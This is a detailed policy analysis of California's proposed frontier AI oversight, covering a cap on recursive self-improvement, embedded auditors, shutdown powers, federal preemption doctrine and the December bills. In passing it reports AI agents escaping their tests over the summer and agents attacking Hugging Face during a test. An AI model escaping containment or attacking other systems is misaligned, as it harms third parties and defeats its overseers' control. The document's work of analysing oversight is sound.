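**A cap would slow safety research.** The Anthropic project in which models outperformed two human researchers was about safety, and it used the kind of agents that a cap might restrict. Exempting safety work would be the natural fix, but it would encourage labs to relabel other work as safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and the product, so a lab could honestly classify it as either. In the worked example, the lab would be back under its limit if it counted the 60,000 chips that produce training data as safety work.

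A separate allowance for automated safety research would be safer than an open exemption. The state could let each lab use a fixed amount of extra computing power for this research if an evaluator approved the projects and the lab shared the results with its competitors. Labs would be less inclined to pass off valuable product research as safety work if they had to give it away. Some safety findings are too dangerous to publish, and the lab could share those with only the evaluator and the state.

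Most of these replies depend on information the state does not yet have, including how much computing power automated research uses now. The monthly reports could start first, along with a short waiting period for new models. The Office of Emergency Services could then set the percentage after two or three quarters of verified figures. If the reports showed a sudden acceleration before then, the office would need authority to set a provisional cap immediately.

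## Federal oversight and whether federal law could displace California's

Congress or a federal court could set aside a California cap on self-improving AI, or any of the agency's other recommendations, once they became law. Newsom justifies going ahead partly by arguing that the federal government has not acted. On 18 November he accused it of failing to create "any form of meaningful AI oversight or accountability," Newsroom America reported.

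Taken literally, the accusation is wrong, because five months earlier federal officials had forced two Anthropic models offline, which no California official could have done. Elsewhere in the November release, the Governor of California more carefully calls the federal approach "voluntary." Several federal measures exist, but few bind anyone outside the government.

### What Washington has in place

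Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a set level becomes a "covered frontier model." The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days. This would happen before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners," according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), so the government may see it well before the public does.

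Developers can decline to take part. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. According to the consultancy EY, some developers had already agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. EY also reports that the administration shelved an earlier draft of the order after White House officials and industry worried about its effect on innovation.

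The administration has kept the framework confidential, which makes it hard to judge how well the early reviews work. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump on 9 September to publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details. In August, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described other undisclosed safety measures and lawmakers' complaints that the strategy was "ad-hoc."

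The order's benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could fall outside it. The developer decides whether to submit a model for examination, so even if the framework had been ready before the attack on Hugging Face, officials would have examined the models involved only if OpenAI had asked.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for all AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*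 (2026) reported that they also agreed to try to keep their tools from hacking other systems.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after its AI task force met the companies. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
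| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but a moral commitment gives nobody a right to sue. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company writes its own minimum standards, much as it writes its own framework under SB 53. The task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It can set more deadlines but can't fine a company for missing one.

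California may be one of the few governments able to enforce part of the accord. If a company falsely told the public that it had hired an independent auditor, Attorney General Bonta could sue it under the state's ban on deceptive business practices, which he is already using against OpenAI. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the claims in that case "novel, untested legal arguments" in an interview for *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), but a case about lying about an auditor would be much more ordinary.

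Export control is the only federal measure that has clearly forced a developer to act, and it is most likely the power the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. Federal officials therefore have a stronger power than California has, but no public standard for when to use it. Newsom's complaint is fair about the lack of federal accountability, but it overstates the lack of federal power.

### The case for a voluntary, national approach

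The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits America's lead in AI to its talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." Administration officials want one federal framework in place of 50 state ones, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. A 2026 White House legislative proposal would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

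There are practical reasons for this approach besides dislike of regulation. Testing a model for hacking may require knowledge of secret vulnerabilities and foreign capabilities, which the National Security Agency has and California's government does not. Voluntary measures can also start sooner. If the six companies meet their December deadline, they will have hired outside auditors about a year before an ordinary California bill signed in 2027 could require it. A voluntary commitment is also easy to correct if it turns out to be a bad idea.

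Voluntary auditing is just as easy to abandon, because a company under pressure to release a model can narrow the auditor's assignment or ignore the findings, and the only penalty is embarrassment. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" even though AI agents had escaped over the summer. The accord does mention future "laws or regulations," and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start." On that view, voluntary auditing is a trial run for a mandatory system, and Newsom would presumably not object if it had an end date.

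### How preemption works

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. This can happen in three ways.

In express preemption, Congress passes a statute that explicitly bars states from regulating a subject. Congress can choose how much state law to displace. For example, a bill could bar states from limiting how companies train models but leave them free to punish fraud committed with AI.

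Federal law can displace a state law even without a clause that says so. Under conflict preemption, a state law gives way if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose California required labs to let an auditor examine a model, and the only available auditor was British. If a federal export order barred the lab from giving any foreigner access, the lab would have to follow the federal order and look for an American auditor. But a voluntary federal framework creates few such conflicts, because a company can obey California's law without breaking any federal duty.

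In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In 1976 California stopped approving new reactors until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1983 that states could not regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, but it upheld the moratorium because California had justified it on economic grounds. California could hardly defend a cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI) the same way, since the cap's whole purpose is safety. For now it doesn't need to, because Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI that could occupy the field.

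A president cannot fill that gap with an executive order. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, and a president needs authority from one of them to change the legal duties of people outside the government. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, from the law firm Manatt, calls Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws "a statement of intent, not a statute." A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it. Without such authority, a president can still order federal lawyers to sue, but a judge decides whether the state law is valid.

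### Attempts to stop state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's spending package with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The House version would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, then still a bill. Senators turned the ban into a condition on federal technology funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. GovTech noted that California's expert report on frontier AI had appeared while the ban was pending. The experts argued that a state could protect consumers and still leave room for federal action, provided it gave people comparable protection.

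Republican leaders failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill that fall, and Trump turned to the courts. His December 2025 order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when it considers such laws preempted, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. The trade commission's theory is that a state may be forcing a company to deceive customers if it requires a model to change its truthful answers. This theory has little to do with SB 53, which does not tell companies what a model should answer.

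States could also lose some federal money under the order. This might worry a state more than a lawsuit would, although agencies can impose only the funding conditions that Congress has authorized.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026, and by around March it had filed no suits, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It later joined a lawsuit that xAI filed against Colorado on 9 April over a law on discrimination by automated systems, with the Justice Department intervening on xAI's side, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it, a request that would wait until the state finished writing its rules.

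xAI has also sued Bonta over AB 2013, a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. SB 53 itself seems to have escaped a lawsuit so far, although Manatt lists it among the laws the task force was considering. The companies it covers may see little reason to spend money fighting a law that mostly requires them to describe what they already do. They would have much more reason to fight a cap on their research.

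Support for preemption has weakened in Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By December, the three leading proposals, including a revised bill from Trahan, would all have left stronger state laws in force.

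### Three bills and a new Congress

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to a comparison that the newsletter Transformer published in December. They differ in what they add:

| Proposal | What it adds | Closest California recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent testing |
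| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Federal approval before an advanced model's release | State-set standards, though California's summary mentions no approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Independent testing and the RSI cap |

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and comes closest to what Newsom wants, but most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, nearly a year after a California law signed in 2027 would normally take effect.

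A promise to preserve "stronger" state laws would still leave unclear which laws qualify. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal regulator but accepted weaker testing, a company could argue that the state's law was weaker overall. Courts can also find that state law conflicts with federal law despite a clause preserving state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal officials had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices, even though the federal statute generally preserved such lawsuits.

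California's shutdown power would be the most exposed to this argument under the MONITOR Act. A company could tell a judge that the Commerce Department had approved its model and that a state order to shut the model down defeated the purpose of that approval. California could cite *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Court let a patient sue over a drug warning label that federal regulators had approved. To avoid years of litigation, Congress should specify whether a state may stop a federally approved model when new evidence of danger appears.

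Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Two days after the election, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that even a technology industry coalition, Chamber of Progress, had asked the new Congress to act. A bill that only displaced state laws now has little chance of passing. A strong federal bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and would normally need 60 votes in the Senate as well.

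The most likely result for the next two years may therefore be no major federal law, which would leave California's in force. Congress could still add a short preemption clause to a spending or defense bill that members of both parties felt they had to pass. The new majority can hold hearings without Trump's signature, and its committees could subpoena the confidential framework for early access.

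### Should California's rules be a floor?

Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. He told reporters that it was "a template for how we should be doing it federally as well," according to Rubio-Licht.

Newsom's two options could have opposite effects. If Congress adopted California's rules and barred states from adding to them, California would need an act of Congress to fix a gap like the one that left the July attack out of SB 53's reporting rules. If Congress instead made the rules a national minimum, California could keep revising its own. Newsom has not made clear whether the template includes his agency's recommendations, which are not yet law, or only statutes such as SB 53. A national version of SB 53 alone would be the worst outcome for him if it blocked California from enacting the recommendations.

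Congress could use the same compromise for AI that it used for car emissions. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can apply for a federal waiver to set stricter ones, and other states can copy them. Manufacturers then face at most two sets of standards. However, the arrangement depends on federal support. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions canceling several California waivers, and the state sued. If Congress used this model for AI, it should give California the authority in the statute itself rather than leave a federal agency to renew it.

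### Interstate commerce

Even without a federal AI law, companies could argue that California's rules burden trade between the states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read this as an implied limit on state laws, especially laws that favor local businesses.

The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Californians had voted to ban the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina had to rebuild barns or stop selling there. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban 5 to 4. The justices rejected the argument that a state law is nearly always invalid just because its practical effects fall mostly outside the state, and the producers had not alleged that the ban favored Californian farmers.

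This helps the agency's testing and standards proposals a good deal. A rule that any model sold in California must pass an independent test, wherever the company trained it, resembles a rule about pork sold in California. Discrimination would also be hard to show, because the rules would fall most heavily on California's own companies.

Even after the decision, a state law can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of them, Amy Coney Barrett, voted for California anyway because she saw no way for a judge to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Judges may find it easier to weigh money lost in a shutdown against damage from a cyberattack.

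The RSI cap is the recommendation most at risk here. A Texas lab might run agents on chips in Texas to improve a model that it never sells. If California limited that work because the lab sells a different product to Californians, the limit would reach much further than the pork law, which concerned the pork being sold. California could reduce the risk by applying the cap only to research that people direct from inside the state or that produces a model offered there. But the first condition would make the cap easier to evade, because it would give a lab a reason to move its researchers to Texas.

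An emergency shutdown order raises a similar problem because about 88 percent of Americans live outside California. A judge would be more likely to uphold an order that stopped AI agents in a San Francisco laboratory than one that shut off a writing assistant nationwide.

Congress could remove this obstacle, because the implied limit applies only where Congress has not authorized the states to act. A federal minimum standard that clearly allowed stricter state laws could protect California from both the commerce argument and preemption.

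### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people and companies speak. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. Judges require a much stronger reason when the state requires an opinion or takes sides in a dispute.

California has lost several of these cases. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a state law that made pregnancy centers post notices about state-funded abortion, among other things. The defendant was Xavier Becerra, then the attorney general, who becomes governor in January. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of two more laws. One made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. The other made websites assess the risk that children would see harmful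 content. The second ruling is awkward for AI regulators because the court blocked the assessment requirement even though the assessments went to the state and not to the public.

Transparency about automated AI research and recursive self-improvement is therefore the most vulnerable recommendation, along with any new duty to write up catastrophic risks. These requirements could make developers state contested opinions, such as "Our research could lead to a loss of human control," as well as facts, such as "Agents used 100,000 chips for experiments last month." Legislators should ask for numbers, test results and incident records wherever they can, and let independent evaluators give their opinions in their own reports.

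California would still have a better argument than it had in the social media case. Disclosures about a model's hacking ability concern product safety, much like crash test results, while definitions of hate speech concern what people may say. Courts have not settled how far that distinction applies to AI.

Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* treats the suit over AB 2013 as a test of AI transparency laws. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI argued in January that the law is too vague and would "eviscerate" trade secret protection by forcing the company to share valuable training data without payment. The payment argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when a government takes property, and a trade secret can be property. SB 53 is better protected against this argument because companies can remove trade secrets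 from what they publish. If the state wants detailed reports on automated research, it should still let companies remove trade secrets from the published versions and should receive the sensitive parts in confidence.

### Foreign affairs and exports

States may not conduct their own foreign policy. An agreement between a president and a foreign government can override a state law, even though an ordinary executive order can't. Another California disclosure law, for example, required insurers to reveal policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors collect on them. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck it down 5 to 4 because it interfered with a settlement process that the president had negotiated with Germany and other countries.

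The RSI cap is the recommendation most vulnerable to this argument. If American and Chinese negotiators agreed on a limit for self-improving AI, a stricter state cap could weaken the president's position by giving away a concession he meant to trade. Without an agreement, the argument is much weaker. Competition with China is a reason for legislators to be careful about a cap, but a general wish to stay ahead does not by itself preempt a state safety law.

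Export controls are more of a problem for security standards and testing. California could require two employees to approve any copying of model weights, but a list of countries to which a company may not send the weights would look like export policy, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The state's testing rules should also excuse a lab from giving an auditor access when federal law forbids it, and the state should then send a different auditor.

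### The patchwork argument

A company that sells one model nationwide could face 50 definitions of an incident, 50 deadlines and 50 audits. This would mainly benefit lawyers and would hurt smaller companies most. Rubio-Licht complains instead that without a federal framework, regulation stops at a state's border. The pork case suggests that state rules can also affect companies outside the state, because producers often follow the rules of a market they need.

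The patchwork of state reporting and audit rules is still small. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar frontier AI laws that mostly apply to a few very large companies. A company that must report within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another can send both reports within 72 hours. States can reduce duplication by accepting one another's forms and audits, as SB 813 encourages California to do. Congress could end the patchwork by passing a good national law, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

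Even a federal law would not give companies a single set of rules, because they also sell abroad. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer's breakouts, starting as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies in October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because of its research exemption.

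The patchwork argument is much more serious for the RSI cap and the shutdown power. If California limited self-improvement to 15 percent of a lab's computing power and New York limited it to 5 percent, a lab that had to obey both would follow New York's limit everywhere, because it can't run a separate research program for each state. The strictest state would in effect set national policy, and voters in the other 49 would have no say. A lab also couldn't obey both states if California ordered it to shut down a model and Texas ordered it to keep the same model running for Texas hospitals.

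Congress would do best to put caps and nationwide shutdowns under one federal regulator and let states set stricter rules for testing and incident reporting. In the meantime, California could write its cap to expire once a federal limit of comparable strength takes effect.

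## Responses to the report and the ASSURE Act

On 7 December, 19 days after Newsom published the recommendations, California legislators introduced bills on several of the same subjects without waiting for Congress. Most people who commented publicly between those dates already favored stricter rules.

### What supporters found in the full report

The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), published on 19 November, contains only endorsements, but several of the supporters had read the full report and mention details that the governor's summary leaves out.

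Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, called the report "excellent." He had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly" and was pleased to find useful advice on how emergency shutdown powers should work. On a first reading, he thought the incident reporting proposals were close to what he would have recommended, though much would depend on the wording of a bill. He also noted that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the verification organizations. Bullock took this as a good sign, but it means the agency left open the decision that will most affect how independent those organizations are.

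Bullock also wrote that on page six the report was "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT," but the governor's release describes only a power to cap it. Both descriptions could be accurate if the state could set the cap at zero, or if the report would ban only self-improvement with no human input and let officials limit automated research that has some. A lab could keep its research agents running under a cap but might have to stop them under a ban, so legislators will need to specify which they mean.

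AVERI, a nonprofit that advocates universal outside audits of frontier AI, agreed with the report that heavy investment in AI research should qualify a company as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. SB 53's revenue test can miss well-funded labs with few sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. A test based on research spending could cover such a company if it also trained a model above the computing threshold.

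AVERI also agreed that the first priority of verification organizations should be to monitor steps toward recursive self-improvement (RSI). This is more debatable, because the incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents escaping from tests, and an auditor who spent the first year studying automated research might miss the next escape.

Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, listed "mandatory embedded evaluators" among the proposals he liked, which supports Politico's account that auditors would work inside the labs. His list also includes state authority to require corrective action, a power the governor's summary omits. Officials might use it more often than the shutdown power, because they could make a lab fix one unsafe test environment while the rest of the lab kept working.

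Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of verification organizations. He expected disagreements over logistics, timing and costs, but wanted legislators to start anyway. He also congratulated Gillian Hadfield, one of the four advisers, who had argued for years that governments should license private organizations to regulate AI. The large role the report gives them is therefore unsurprising.

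Several of these supporters have an interest in the outcome. AVERI and Fathom have both campaigned for independent verification, and the Secure AI Project now sponsors one of the December bills. They know the subject well, and their support is good evidence that specialists who wanted more oversight think the proposals are competent, but weak evidence that anyone else supports them.

Jason Wolfe, who has worked at OpenAI on the document that sets out how its models should behave, also endorsed many of the ideas and promised to advocate for them. He spoke for himself and made no commitments on OpenAI's behalf.

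### Becerra's pledge

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on." According to the Governor of California, Becerra intends to work with the Legislature to pass "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority." He argued that people will trust the technology only if someone checks the companies' claims.

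Becerra's list covers every main recommendation except the cap on self-improving AI. He added that he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to," which could include a cap later. He may have left it out because it is the most contested proposal, or only because his statement was short. Either way, he can sign a bill on standards and audits and veto a cap without breaking his promise.

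The pledge also leaves the timing of a law open. Becerra said that California's position as a state without the strongest law "begins to change in January," when he takes office. He did not promise a signed law by then, and he would need the Legislature to pass one.

### Legislators and the attorney general

Assembly members had promised new legislation before the agency finished its report. At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, they questioned AI executives and experts about cases where companies had lost control of agents. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that the members also asked the companies to help write the new rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee and wrote AB 1405, said it was unacceptable to release models "into the wild" and then live with the consequences. She promised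 a package of bills as soon as the Legislature returned.

Supporters in Sacramento often justify state action by pointing to federal inaction. When legislators approved SB 813 in late August, Senator Jerry McNerney said in his *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. McNerney had written a federal law on AI in government while he was in Congress.

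Attorney General Rob Bonta made a similar argument on 7 December. According to Focal News, he said he was "not holding [his] breath" for Congress to pass a law like the one he was sponsoring, and that California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there. He also said his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53 and investigating xAI's Grok chatbot. Bonta would probably enforce whatever the Legislature passes. He has useful experience of the current law's limits, but also an interest in gaining more power over companies he is investigating or suing.

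### What the AI companies have said

Anthropic came closest to addressing the shutdown proposal, but did so before the report appeared. In October it wrote to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI systems that pose severe risks, according to a Politico story that Leathley cites. The agency would give that power to the state, and the governor's summary does not mention a judge. The difference matters considerably to Anthropic because federal officials forced its two models offline in June. If they had needed a court order, they would have had to show a judge some evidence first.

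OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the November recommendations as a whole. It had already asked California to widen SB 53 and had supported the two audit laws, so it could hardly object to the general direction. It could still oppose a particular bill. In 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress to license powerful AI models, but the next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government should set the rules.

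Google and Meta also appear to have made no statement on the recommendations. There is reason to expect them to resist the shutdown power, because both objected in 2024 to SB 1047, which had a similar requirement for companies. But both have since signed the White House accord and agreed to hire outside auditors, so they might now accept auditors and focus on who chooses them.

The main trade associations also seem to have been quiet, although the California Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance had fought the audit bills. They had little to gain from attacking an advisory report. Companies and their lobbyists often wait to ask for specific changes until a bill reaches its first committee, when staff publish an analysis that usually lists the organizations for and against it.

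### The White House and other critics

The White House does not appear to have answered the report directly, although Newsom attacked Trump when he released it in Washington. The recommendations conflict with the administration's preference for voluntary commitments and a single national framework. Opponents could easily dismiss the plan as a campaign document because Newsom has presidential ambitions. Becerra's adoption of most of it would weaken that argument, since he has no need to help Newsom's campaign.

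There is little published criticism of the recommendations themselves. Bureau of AI made the most substantive objection on 23 November. It grouped California's shutdown power with proposals in Congress and argued that they all depend on someone being able to recognize an imminent catastrophe and act on it. It wanted lawmakers to establish what evidence would trigger an order, who could give it and whether anyone had tested the procedure. Bullock, who had read the report's advice on shutdown powers, was more satisfied, so the full text may already answer some of these questions. Lawmakers will still have to turn that advice into rules that a court can apply.

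Other advocates agree with the recommendations but want them adopted sooner. AVERI asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, and Woodside urged him and the Legislature to act immediately, according to Newsroom America. Newsom could achieve little with his existing powers, because almost all of the recommendations need a statute.

### What Californians think

Newsom's administration had also asked the public about AI through Engaged California, an online deliberation program that it opened to every state resident in May 2026. It reported the results in October. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes had the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how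 people can use AI safely.

The agency's recommendations only partly match these priorities. Independent testing and state standards would make companies more accountable, but the governor's summary does not include a right for injured people to sue. It also omits data centers and their use of water and electricity. The third theme is about how people use AI, but most of the recommendations are about how companies develop it. One participant wanted companies to "open up their black box" and another wanted tests for bias before release, and a verification organization could help with both. None of the three themes covers emergency shutdowns or self-improving AI.

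Engaged California was open to anyone, so its participants were not a random sample. If half of Californians were worried about AI, and worried residents were ten times as likely to take part as the rest, about 91 percent of participants would be worried. Recruiting more people the same way would not correct the error. Newsroom America gives neither the number of participants nor the share who supported each theme. The exercise is a good source of concerns that officials might have overlooked, but it can't show how many voters share them.

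Ordinary polls avoid this problem, but their results can depend on how the questions are worded. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of SB 1047, commissioned a poll in which 77 percent of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned another in which 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The two polls used very different wording, and each result favored the position of the group that commissioned it.

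A poll would be more informative if it described a drawback along with each benefit. Pollsters might ask whether the state should be able to shut down a chatbot that millions of people use to stop an attack on another company, or whether labs should delay new models by two months so outsiders can test them. Many people who favor "safety testing" may have no firm opinion on either question.

### The ASSURE Act

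The ASSURE Act most directly addresses the recommendation on independent oversight. It would place outside auditors inside companies that build AI and let state officials halt model training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The summary does not include the bill's authors, number, penalties or start date, and it notes that the reported details include no estimate of the cost to companies.

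The legislators writing the bill have to decide what the agency left open, beginning with who chooses the auditors and who pays them. The available accounts don't cover either question, or whether the auditors would be the verification organizations that the state is preparing to designate under SB 813, or whether an auditor would work in a lab permanently or visit for each new model.

The penalty for refusing an auditor access will matter as much as the right of access. Even a short delay to a major product could cost a lab far more than SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, so if the penalty were that size, a lab could save money by refusing access and paying the fine. Legislators could prevent this by barring the lab from releasing the model until the auditor had finished.

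The power to halt training, as reported, is narrower than the power the agency recommended. The Governor of California's November release describes an order to shut down a model, which could apply to a product already in use. An order to halt training stops a company from finishing or improving a model but doesn't necessarily stop the copies the company is already running.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so if the ASSURE Act had been in force and covered only training, OpenAI could have argued that the state had no power to stop them. Companies often use the same practice environments for training and testing, which would make that argument harder to settle during an emergency. The bill could avoid the problem by covering any operation of a model, whether for training, testing, internal work or customers.

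The act would also extend California's AI rules to more companies and to model development, as Washenko reported. It could cover more companies by adopting the research-spending test that AVERI praised, or by lowering or removing SB 53's revenue threshold. The choice would determine whether the act reaches a few well-funded labs with no products or hundreds of small developers.

### What else legislators introduced that day

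KTVU reported that senators introduced a "landmark legislative package" on 7 December. The story's web address refers to two bills, and the most likely pair is the ASSURE Act and Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The package's safety standards and shutdown plans would fit the ASSURE Act. Stronger human oversight would fit Becker's bill, as would the moratorium on self-improving AI if it is the same as his waiting period.

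This is an inference, since KTVU's summary doesn't name the bills. Bauer-Kahan's promised package may be separate and come later from the Assembly. Legislators can normally introduce bills until the second half of February.

This table compares the recommendations with what was public about the bills on the day.

| Recommendation | In the December bills | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| State-set baseline standards | Safety standards appear in the package, but the bill that contains them is unclear | Taken up, details unknown |
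| Mandatory independent testing at every stage | ASSURE would put auditors inside companies, and evaluators would verify the monthly reports in Becker's bill | Taken up, but the stages are unspecified |
| Wider incident reporting | No mention | Apparently left out |
| Verified shutdown procedures | Emergency shutdown plans appear in the package | Taken up, with no mention of verification |
| State power to order an emergency shutdown | ASSURE would let officials halt training | Altered, and apparently narrower |
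| Power to cap RSI | Becker's bill would limit its share of computing power and add a waiting period | Taken up in more detail |
| Transparency about automated AI research | Becker's bill would require monthly reports on how labs divide their computing power | Partly taken up |

Incident reporting is surprisingly absent from press accounts of the ASSURE Act. It has the clearest evidence of any of the recommendations, because SB 53 did not cover the summer's most serious incidents. It is also inexpensive, and Becerra specifically promised it. The act may address it in a clause that reporters did not mention. If not, legislators could amend SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident in a short separate bill, which could pass while they were still debating the harder proposals.

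The ASSURE Act would also widen the set of companies that California regulates, while Becker's bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs. Both choices are defensible, because auditing many companies is easier to justify than capping their research. But the sixth-fastest lab could have auditors on site and no limit on RSI, so the state would need a quick way to add it to Becker's list if the auditors found that it had moved ahead.

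### From introduction to law

California's constitution generally bars committees from hearing a new bill during a regular session until the 31st day after its introduction. A bill introduced on 7 December would reach that day on 7 January 2027. Three-quarters of a house can vote to skip the wait.

In the Senate, the Rules Committee decides which policy committees will hear each bill. Bills that would cost the state a lot then go to the Appropriations Committee, which usually sets them aside and announces at a single hearing which ones will advance. Members can stop a bill there without a public vote on its merits. Both December bills could be at risk because they would require specialist staff, and Becker had not yet worked out the cost of independent evaluation.

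If a bill passes the Senate by early June, it goes through the same steps in the Assembly, probably including the committee Bauer-Kahan chaired. Both houses must agree on the final text before they adjourn in September. The governor then has until about mid-October to sign or veto the last bills.

The votes needed and the starting date depend on the route:

| Route | Votes needed | Earliest effect |
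|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 21 of 40 senators and 41 of 80 Assembly members | 1 January 2028, if the governor signs it in 2027 |
| Urgency bill | 27 senators and 54 Assembly members | As soon as the governor signs it, in theory in January 2027 |
| Ordinary bill in a special session | 21 senators and 41 Assembly members | The 91st day after the special session ends |

Democrats held 60 Assembly seats and 30 Senate seats at the start of the previous session. If their margin is about the same now, they could pass an urgency bill without Republicans, but they could lose only six votes in the Assembly and three in the Senate. Senators from districts with many AI workers might use that leverage to weaken a cap. Under the constitution, an urgency bill also cannot create a new office, so legislators would have to give the work to an existing agency or set up a new commission through an ordinary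 bill.

A charge to pay for auditors could also need a two-thirds vote. California treats most state charges as taxes, which need approval from two-thirds of each house, but it exempts fees that cover the reasonable cost of inspections and audits. A fee that paid only for auditors could pass by a simple majority. If legislators also used it to fund AI research or help displaced workers, companies could argue that it was a tax.

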